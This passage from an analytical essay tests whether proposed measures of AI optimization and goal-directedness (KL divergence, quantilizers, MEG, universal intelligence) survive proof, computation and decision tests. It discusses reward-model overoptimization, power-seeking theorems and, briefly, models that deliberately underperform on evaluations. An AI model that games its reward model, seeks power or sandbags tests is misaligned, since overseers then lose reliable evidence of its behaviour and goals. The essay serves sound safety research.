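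The theorem's guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recommends designs like quantilizers, but if its railway agent started from four equally likely states, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would choose randomly between the crash and the best state. The chance of a crash would double from 25% to 50%, as the theorem permits. *when to use quantilization* gives the intuition for when the base distribution can be trusted: a teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes the teacher often makes.

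MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten decisions in a row, some sequences of actions can become 10 billion times as likely as they were for the human. The guarantee is then almost useless against a harm that depends on the whole sequence.

### When the average error is known

Taylor's theorem assumes only that the unknown cost isn't negative. Developers often know a bit more, such as the average gap between a reward model's scores and people's real judgments on answers written by the reference model. The useful quantity is then the sum of P(x)²/Q(x) over all answers, where Q is the reference model's distribution and P is the new one. Aminian and colleagues call this sum coverage.

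By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected error under P is at most the square root of the coverage times the root-mean-square error under Q. In the disaster example, suppose the scoring model is wrong by 1,000 about the disastrous action and right about everything else, so that its root-mean-square error is 1. The agent that takes that action 20% of the time has a coverage of about 40,000, which limits its expected error to about 200, and its actual expected error is about the same. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a coverage of 10, which limits its expected error to about 3.2. KL divergence is about 3.3 bits for both agents, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

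The table compares these quantities for best-of-n sampling and a quantilizer, in bits, assuming no ties.

| Quantity | Best of 1,024 answers | Quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 | What a limit on it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 8.6 | 10 | A limit on how much any bounded reward can rise |
| Logarithm of coverage | 9.0 | 10 | A limit on expected error, if the average squared error is known |
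| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 10 | 10 | A limit on every non-negative expected cost |
| Average 2008 score | 10.8 | 11.4 | None of these |

Best-of-n sampling also has Taylor's guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. An answer can be selected only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. This one-line proof works with or without ties. The bound is probably more relevant to safety than the better-known one on KL divergence.

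Newer theorems on these sampling methods do use such measures. Aminian and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-n that picks among the n answers at random, favouring those with higher scores. They prove bounds on its KL divergence and on its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. They also report that Huang and colleagues proved ordinary best-of-n suffers from overoptimization when n is large and the scoring model's error is fixed. Huang and colleagues' remedy penalizes chi-squared divergence, which is coverage minus 1. Coverage passes the proof test here because people wanted to know how much harm a faulty scoring model could do before anyone suggested using coverage to measure it.

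### Heavy-tailed errors

Companies often train language models to get high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. They hope that a model that stays close to where it started won't find the reward model's worst errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

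The method is to choose a high threshold t and make errors above it occur with probability c/t, for some constant c. Each such error adds at least t to the score, so the average score rises by at least about c however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of these errors has increased. With heavy tails, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence falls towards zero as t increases.

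For example, suppose an error exceeds any level t above 1 with probability 1/t³ and is independent of the answer's true quality. The table below shows the results for c = 10. Its last column applies the same method to errors that exceed t with probability e⁻ᵗ, which aren't heavy-tailed.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | Average error (originally 1.5) | KL divergence, heavy tail (bits) | KL divergence, exponential tail (bits) |
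|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.52 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.22 | 14.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0004 | 14.4 |

In the last row, the model's answers are no better than before, but someone who looked only at the score and the KL divergence would think it had improved enormously while barely changing. With exponential errors, the method raises the average error from 1 to 11, which requires a KL divergence of at least about 11 bits under any method.

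Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true quality isn't heavy-tailed, its average can't move far when the KL divergence is small. Together, the two results imply that the score can rise without limit while true quality stays the same or gets worse. Another theorem applies this to language models, which write one token at a time and get a score for the finished text.

The theorem becomes false if the largest ratio replaces KL divergence. In the row for 1,000, the errors above the threshold have become 10 million times as likely, but an agent that can't make any outcome more than ten times as likely can't raise the average error above 15, whatever the shape of the tail. So the theorem depends on KL divergence. It also answers whether staying close to the reference model protects people from the reward model's mistakes, a question they can ask without mentioning KL divergence. KL divergence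 therefore passes this test, although in an odd way, because the theorem proves that it can't provide the protection people wanted from it.

The broader lesson doesn't depend on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that picks at random from all the answers scoring above some threshold. They suggest that this could represent an agent that takes any acceptable action, and it is also exactly what a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, the average true quality returns to its starting level if the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. In both settings, the outcome depends on the shape of the error distribution, which no measure of how hard the agent optimizes would reveal.

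Even light tails aren't enough if errors depend on quality. In one of the paper's examples, quality follows a bell curve, but the scoring model makes errors only on answers of middling quality. Those errors also follow a bell curve, with twice the spread. Nearly all the answers with very high scores are middling ones whose scores were raised by large errors, so selecting for very high scores doesn't improve quality.

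How much this matters in practice depends on real reward models. The two open models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers searched for inputs with extremely high scores and calculated that using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only about 0.02. They didn't search every possible input, and they claim only that the policies in their theorem exist, not that training would find them. A reward model with bounded scores would rule out such policies.

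### Theorems about imperfect alignment

The theorems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* use the same "optimizing power" k as the railway example. It looks like a measure, but Cross and colleagues require only the behaviour at zero and in the limit that the example showed, and that the agent's expected value never falls as k rises.

Any relabelling of k that keeps zero at zero, preserves the order and still goes to infinity also meets these conditions. Squaring k would turn a power of 10 into 100, and raising it to the sixth power would turn it into a million. The definition even allows an agent that jumps to its favourite state as soon as k is above zero. This makes k a free parameter, so we can't tell whether an agent with k = 50 optimizes more than one with k = 5 unless both follow the same rule.

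The proofs don't require it to be anything more. One theorem assumes that humans consider no state perfect, and that developers can guarantee only that the agent's values differ from human ones in at most a fraction β of the states. A catastrophic set of values can pass the developers' check exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. To prove that such values exist, Cross and colleagues start with human values and change only one, raising the value of the state humans like least to 1, the highest possible. That state becomes the agent's unique favourite, and in the limit the agent goes there. Twenty railway switches have over a million possible states, so one wrong value in a million would be enough for a catastrophe.

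The proof works equally well if we replace "as k goes to infinity" with "if the agent reaches its favourite state". The same is true of the theorem on agents that care about everything humans care about but make different trade-offs. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Both proofs depend only on which possible state the agent likes best. Ordinary expected utility provides this, so k fails the proof test.

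This weakens the paper's practical advice more than its theorems. Cross and colleagues conclude that their results favour AI designs that limit optimization pressure. But to set a limit, a designer would need to know how much power is too much, and results about what happens as power approaches infinity can't establish that.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the main theorem does contain a load-bearing quantity measured in bits, but the bits measure something else. They are the mutual information between the true reward function and the proxy, meaning how much the designer has managed to tell the agent about what people want. For an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the proxy, performance can't stay above a safety threshold unless

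mutual information ≥ (1/a) × KL(threshold ‖ arbitrary goal)

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The KL divergence is between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold and one that lands heads with a probability slightly above the average result of optimizing an arbitrary goal. With a threshold of 0.5, a second probability of 0.01, and a equal to one in a million, the designer has to convey at least 2.3 million bits.

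The bound grows so large because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so must give the agent a long list of acceptable alternatives. The argument assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* relaxes this assumption by letting outcomes in the same group share a value, but still treats different groups as unrelated. People who expect AI systems to generalize well from human examples will probably reject that, and better measures of optimization wouldn't change their minds.

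Mutual information matters to this proof, since a message can't convey more information than its length in bits. But mutual information here measures how well the designer specified the goal. The theorem accounts for how strongly the agent optimizes only by assuming that it maximizes expected proxy reward, which is the fallback again.

Another theorem in the paper, Goldilocks' Law, has a parameter λ that the authors do call "optimization pressure". The agent maximizes λ times its expected proxy reward, minus its KL divergence from a safe starting distribution. The theorem guarantees that some proxy and some positive λ will beat the starting distribution, even if the designer can convey very little information, as long as some starting policies are better than others. The authors prove this by calculating how true value changes as λ begins to rise from zero. The rate is proportional to how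 much the starting policies vary in true value, so it is positive.

The proof depends little on the KL penalty because it uses only the very start of optimization. A cruder rule could raise each policy's probability in proportion to how far its proxy reward exceeds the average. This would start in the same direction, so the proof would still work if the proxy's random errors were bounded. KL divergence earns a partial pass because it makes the calculation neater. λ fails the check for doubled utilities because doubling the proxy reward has the same effect as doubling λ. The theorem also doesn't establish which value of λ is safe.

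Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a policy conclusion from earlier theorems about Goodhart's law. They argue that training never produces exactly the model its objective describes, and that the objective never captures exactly what the developer wants. They divide the first gap into errors from limited model capacity, limited data and imperfect training, all measured in units of the objective. They want a principled limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI because nobody can tell in advance how much optimization will turn these gaps into a disaster. Their argument relies on that amount being unknown, so it doesn't need a number for it, but anyone enforcing the limit would.

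### Power-seeking without a measure

Some of the best-known theorems on AI risk don't use an optimization measure. They concern instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things, such as staying alive or gaining power, are useful for almost any goal.

The basic argument relies on counting outcomes. Suppose one door leads to outcome A, and another leaves open a choice between B and C. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so a maximizer will take the second door two times out of three. Most goals therefore give an agent a reason to keep its options open, which is a simple form of power.

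The result doesn't depend on perfect maximization. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that starts from three equally likely outcomes gets its favourite with probability 2/3 and its second choice with probability 1/3. It is more likely to end up with B or C than with A unless A is its favourite, so the result again holds for two thirds of the possible rankings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) generalizes this kind of argument to many decision rules, including quantilizers. The argument requires that changing a rule's parameters can point it at different outcomes, which is close to what Flint called retargetability. A rule either meets this condition or doesn't, and the argument uses no measure of how strongly the rule optimizes.

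*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses an even more general setting. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of at least three final outcomes, and always maximizes expected utility. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by choosing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling out any utility function.

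Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal has some truth but may not predict much. No definition of power that makes it convergent can rank every pair of options, so in many situations the theory doesn't predict what an agent will do. It is more informative about agents with a real chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney wrote partly in response to the philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad, who had questioned whether earlier arguments supported the claim. Their dispute is about which goals and situations the theorems cover, and it doesn't depend on how to measure optimization.

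A measure might help in one place. Tarsney calls expected utility maximization a substantive assumption, and doubts the common argument that any sufficiently optimized agent will behave that way because optimization removes exploitable agents. If a theorem replaced "sufficiently optimized" with a number and showed that agents above it seek power, one of the main arguments about AI risk would depend on an optimization measure.

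## Test three: can it be computed on real AI systems?

To compute a measure on a real AI system, someone has to find the inputs that would be given in a worked example. Most optimization measures need some or all of four inputs: a goal, a baseline, a set of possible outcomes, and a model of the environment that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. Anyone judging a measure should list the inputs it needs and check which ones exist for the system in question.

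| Input | Chess program | Language model answering questions | AI agent working on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Winning | A high score from a reward model, as a proxy for what people want | Its instructions, plus any goals that nobody knows about |
| Baseline | Random legal moves | The reference model | Nobody has agreed on one |
| Possible outcomes | Win, draw or loss | Texts, which anyone with the model can sample | Nobody can list them |
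| Model of the environment | The rules and an opponent | Hardly needed, since the answer is the outcome | Only rough simulations |

If the inputs exist, the judge computes the value and asks someone else to repeat the calculation. Finally, the judge checks whether the value predicts anything that the fallback doesn't. A computable measure may still not be useful if it only ranks five programs in the order everyone expected.

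### KL divergence from a reference model

KL divergence is easy to compute because it needs neither a goal nor a model of the environment. A researcher samples answers from the trained model and looks up the probability that the trained model and the reference model each give to those answers. Language models calculate these probabilities anyway as they write. If the trained model gives an answer a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ and the reference model gives it e⁻⁴⁶, that answer counts as 6 nats, and the average over many answers estimates the divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the researcher can skip the sampling and use the known bound as the value. Outsiders can repeat the calculation only if they have access to both models' probabilities.

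It is harder to tell whether the number predicts anything, and most of the evidence starts with an experiment at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure how far a language model can be optimized against a reward model before its answers get worse. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Their two optimization methods were best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

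The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these two curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data for each proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how quickly overoptimization cancels the gains. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. At 25 nats, the answers would be no better than the original model's.

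Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then tested how well it predicted results for up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for different proxies.

The best-of-n results are weaker evidence for KL divergence than they seem, because the KL value is calculated directly from n, and a curve written in terms of n would predict equally well. Reinforcement learning provides better evidence. Across several strengths of KL penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the model had reached. Runs with the same number of training steps could end up at different points on the curve, so KL divergence was more informative than the step count.

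In the same experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. It only made training level off earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping it sooner. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

They also warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get similar gains. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, whereas in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, so the proxy score was a better basis for comparing them than KL divergence.

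KL divergence passes the computation test, but only for tracking one optimization method on one kind of model. In the experiment, the gold model replaced human judges, and the paper says the curves might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

### How much optimization the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the proxy led to better gold scores, but they didn't find a tidy formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence in nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

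√(min{log M, K})

Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. Moving further from the reference model doesn't help when there is little data, and extra data doesn't help when the KL limit is tight.

The proof treats optimization as picking a good answer from a collection whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A limit of K nats means the average reward can't rise by more than σ√(2K), which explains the square root in the 2022 curves. The amount of data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and only a fraction p of them will be relevant to a new question. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every relevant answer couldn't gain more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of these limits.

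So the useful KL limit is about log(pM), and collecting ten times as much data raises it by about 2.3 nats. Going from 8 nats to 10.3 raises the ceiling on the gain by only 13%. The law doesn't give the initial limit of 8 nats, because p is an idealization and nobody can look it up for a real reward model.

The researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For every amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any number of samples.

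The proposed curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peak scores. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy barely distinguish it from the proposed curve. For the two larger proxies, the proposed curve did significantly better than log M. When added noise changed about a third of the labels, the proposed curve's fit fell to around 95% or 96%, and log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

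These tests support the part of the law about data, but the part about KL divergence rests more on the proof and the 2022 results. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights stored answers. They didn't train any language models against their proxies, and no human judged the results. The law describes the best achievable gain, so it doesn't predict how quickly answers get worse once a company has optimized a proxy too far.

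### Putting the goal back in

KL divergence ignores the goal, so it is odd to call it a measure of optimization. Gao and colleagues noted that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL divergence without improving either score. A small, well-aimed change can also make a large difference to behaviour. KL divergence tracked optimization in their experiments because the reward model supplied the goal and the method stayed the same.

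Researchers can account for the goal again by using the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure, which counts only the smallest KL divergence that would have achieved the same average score. The exponential rule from the railway example achieves this minimum. Aouad and colleagues applied that rule to their pools of 8,192 answers and calculated the KL divergence exactly for each pool. They weren't trying to compute Garrabrant's measure, but their method shows that it can be computed for a language model.

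If scores follow a bell curve, raising their average by m standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2 nats. The best of 1,024 answers is about 3.25 standard deviations above average, which requires at least 5.3 nats. The actual KL divergence is 5.9 nats, so nearly all of it is needed to reach that score. If a reinforcement learning run reached the same score with a KL divergence of 50 nats, about 45 of them would have been unnecessary. Measuring KL divergence against this minimum could be a more useful way to compare methods than KL divergence alone.

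The same pool of answers is enough to compute Yudkowsky's 2008 measure, with the reference model as the baseline. For example, the eighth best of 8,192 answers scores 10 bits. A pool of that size can't measure much beyond 13 bits, and each further bit requires doubling the number of answers. The measure is therefore computable on a real language model, within limits, if the goal is a high score from a particular reward model. For an agent acting on the open internet, nobody can supply the baseline or list the outcomes.

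### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure how well an agent achieves goals in general. In their framework, an agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. An agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. An environment that needs a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits gets about one in a million.

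The formula doesn't need a baseline, and the goals come with the environments, but nobody can compute it. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, and no procedure can determine in every case whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter accepted this and compared their formula to the standard definition of a random sequence, which isn't computable either. In practice, people check sequences for particular patterns, but if they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a reasonable defence of the formula as a definition, but calculating a number still requires an approximation.

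The weights cause a worse problem because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, or in the formal version with the "reference machine". The choice of language can change the weights greatly because the length appears in an exponent. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice matters little, since switching languages adds at most the length of a translator to any program, but even a 10-bit translator can change the weights by a factor of about 1,000.

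*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows that the choice of programming language can make a single environment dominate the score. For any environment, one can design a language in which the one-digit program "1" simulates it and every other environment needs a program that begins with at least 21 zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than a millionth. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue scores as one of the most intelligent agents possible, although Legg and Hutter had ranked it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward.

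A natural programming language with no such tricks would still give nearly all the weight to simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the others almost completely determines the score. Treating environments equally doesn't work either. Hibbard proved that if environments never return to an earlier state, and all those of the same size count equally, every agent gets the same score. In such a collection, the past provides no information about the future, so agents have nothing to learn. Someone has to decide which regularities matter, and Hibbard suggested using an ordinary programming language with numerical quantities, to make the environments more like the physical world.

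Shane Legg had criticized Yudkowsky's measure for ignoring how optimizers get their results, and he later helped build a working approximation to universal intelligence. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generate random programs, use each as an environment, and average the rewards an agent collects. Short programs turn up more often, so the average gives them more weight without a separate weighting step. Legg and Veness discard any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a single cycle. They also run each program twice, once with the sign of its rewards flipped, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

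The programs are in BF, a language with only eight symbols, to which the researchers added an instruction for random numbers. They tested a handful of learning algorithms, mostly on 10,000 programs each. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the algorithms ranked in the order the researchers expected, with the most sophisticated one first. It did worse in shorter runs because it learned slowly. The researchers also varied details such as the number of tape symbols, which hardly changed the results, but they tried only one language.

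The approximation partly passes this test. People can compute it and repeat the computation, but on small learning algorithms. Its main result was a ranking of the algorithms that the researchers already expected, though giving the top algorithm more time to plan also consistently raised its score. Legg and Veness looked through some of the environments and found many of those with about 30 symbols incomprehensible. Success in the test environments is probably some evidence of learning ability, but it is hard to know what it would imply about a language model's ability to cause harm.

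### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which quantifies the intentional stance by measuring how well a goal predicts what a system does.

To compute it, a researcher picks a possible goal and works out how an agent with that goal would behave at every level of competence. At each level, the prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves the required expected utility, because anything less random would add an unsupported assumption. The researcher then takes whichever prediction best fits the agent's actual behaviour and measures how much better it does than assuming the agent acts at random:

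MEG = maximum over β of the average of [log π_β(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

For a single decision, π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, the policy acts at random, and when β is very large, it almost always chooses the best action.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which, chosen at random, contains cheese. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction assigns that move a probability of 80%. The natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual move then averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, MEG is 0.69 nats.

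If the mouse always turns left instead, its KL divergence from random behaviour is still 0.69 nats, the same as for the mouse that always finds the cheese. But knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict which way this mouse will turn, so its MEG for cheese is zero. In general, MEG is the KL divergence from random behaviour minus the part that the goal can't explain, so unlike plain KL divergence, it depends on a goal.

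MEG also passes the check for arbitrary units, because doubling the utilities halves the best β. Multiplying the utilities by −1 doesn't change MEG, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues think this is appropriate because always avoiding the cheese isn't accidental, and they suggest that anyone who disagrees add a minus sign.

The researchers tested MEG on a grid of 40 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its MEG fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target area. MEG for the official goal fell, because more behaviours would have succeeded. But when they used a neural network to search for the goal that best explained the agent's moves, MEG stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so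 looked strongly directed at them.

Getting a useful value for a language model is much harder. The calculation requires running many different behaviours in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be intractable for large systems. The result also depends heavily on which variables the researcher measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues don't think measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it writes would be very informative. MEG can also be misleadingly low if the researcher doesn't measure what the system is really pursuing. MEG gets a partial pass because the published values are for toy systems.

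### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A language model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

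For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model can measure blocks well enough to reach 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

Performance at full ability is the difficult input, and the researchers estimated it from subtasks. In their simulated world, blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so a model can improve its estimate by measuring a block repeatedly. The researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then applied errors of that size to the blocks in the tower task and calculated how tall the towers would have been if the model had measured that carefully. Other tasks tested planning, or carrying out a plan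 despite random disturbances.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, even on tasks with five blocks or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 11.32 cm for one of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built the towers without doing so.

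For one model on one task, this score rises in proportion to average reward, so it adds nothing to expected utility. It is more useful for comparing models with different abilities, and the evidence for that use is fairly good. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, and its score reflected this. The models ranked roughly the same across all four main tasks, and except for the Gemini models, the ranking largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

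The measure's main weakness is that it relies on models using their full abilities on the subtasks. If a model takes too few measurements in both settings, it will seem incapable and can still score 1. This would be a serious problem with a model that deliberately does badly on tests. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses, and AI systems have improved a lot since early 2025. Everitt and colleagues wanted hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before treating goal-directedness as a robust property. The measure comes closer than MEG to passing this test, since it produced values for commercial models and anyone can run the published code. But it works only for tasks that divide neatly into subtasks, and only for the goal in the prompt.

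### Looking inside the model

An agent can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this by reading an agent's beliefs from its internal activity. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids of different sizes.

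The model made the best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. But a key that had no use could distract it. In one set of grids, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistakes were moves towards the key.

The researchers then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It reconstructed walls imprecisely but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues concluded that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

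That conclusion seems too strong. The model's moves were best on the real map about 87% of the time, compared with 82.5% on the reconstructed map, so its supposed beliefs predicted its behaviour less well than the real map did. The researchers attribute this to the probe, which reduces a blurred picture to single positions. When they allowed up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, the reconstructed maps predicted the moves better than the real one. But with that many positions allowed, some wrong moves will look right by chance.

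It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. The researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. This changed its moves only when they did it in every layer at once and at particular points in the text. The study doesn't combine its results into a single measure of goal-directedness, so there is no measure to judge yet. But if probes improve, they could supply information about what the agent takes the situation to be, which measures based on behaviour lack.

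### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On this view, a score describes how well the observer's model fits the system, and a different model may fit equally well.

Much of their argument concerns how to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or something to eat, and it may want it now or later. Each description of its goal can give a different score. The grid experiment with the enlarged target supports their argument, since the same behaviour looked weakly directed at the whole area and strongly directed at its nearest squares. MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded much of this by describing MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness.

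The example of a grid without cheese is less convincing. Every way of moving is equally good on that grid, so random wandering looks the same as searching for cheese. MEG is zero whatever the mouse does, which seems right because no behaviour there could show whether the mouse wants cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a stronger objection about agents that respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese and move at the same time, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. The causal diagram that MEG relies on then contains a loop, and the game theory methods that can handle loops soon require too much computation as the number of choices grows. This limits MEG in the cases that matter most, because AI agents increasingly work with people and with other agents.

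They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because many different sets of weights can store the same solution, and a classifier that reads raw weights may miss what they have in common. Arghal and colleagues, who cite the critique, found the approximate location of a single model's goal by reading its activity, although a model can represent where a square is without trying to reach it.

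The two sides are closer than the title of the critique suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions, and that the approach of Everitt and colleagues could in theory separate goals from abilities. Although the measures depend on an observer's choices, two teams can still agree on a number if they first write down the same goal and variables. They can do this when measuring how fully a model pursues the task in its prompt. It is much harder when they want to discover a goal that nobody gave the model, because they would have to guess what to measure.

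## Test four: has it changed a safety decision?

To apply the decision test, a judge should start with a recorded safety decision and check whether the record includes a value of the measure. If it does, the judge should ask whether the people involved would have made the same choice had the value been different. A judge who starts from the measure instead will soon find a paper recommending it for safety decisions, and may mistake that recommendation for a use.

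The last step identifies numbers that did not affect the decision. Suppose a company delays a model and reports that it has a KL divergence of 40 nats from the reference model and helped testers plan a cyberattack in 6 of 20 attempts. The divergence made no difference if the company would also have delayed the model at 4 nats, but it was the reason for the delay if a written company rule requires another month of testing above 30 nats.

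A written decision rule is the best evidence that a measure changed a safety decision, because it shows what the decision would have been at other values of the measure. Companies keep much of their reasoning private, so the absence of a measured value from public documents is only weak evidence that nobody used one. But a measure can pass this test only if someone produces a record of its use, and its supporters are responsible for doing so.

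### KL penalties in training

KL divergence has the best chance of passing, because developers use it while they train models. A company that trains a language model on human feedback often tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where β is the price of moving away from the reference model. The developer can fix β and accept whatever divergence results. Or the developer can fix a KL budget and adjust β during training, raising it when the model goes over budget and lowering it when the model has room to spare.

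A simple case shows how the two settings are related. If the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best policy for a given β raises the average reward by σ²/β, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. When σ is 1, a β of 0.5 gives 2 nats, 0.25 gives 8 and 0.1 gives 50. Halving β quadruples the divergence, and so does doubling every reward at a fixed β. Interpreting a value of β therefore requires knowing the units of the reward, whereas a budget in nats doesn't depend on them.

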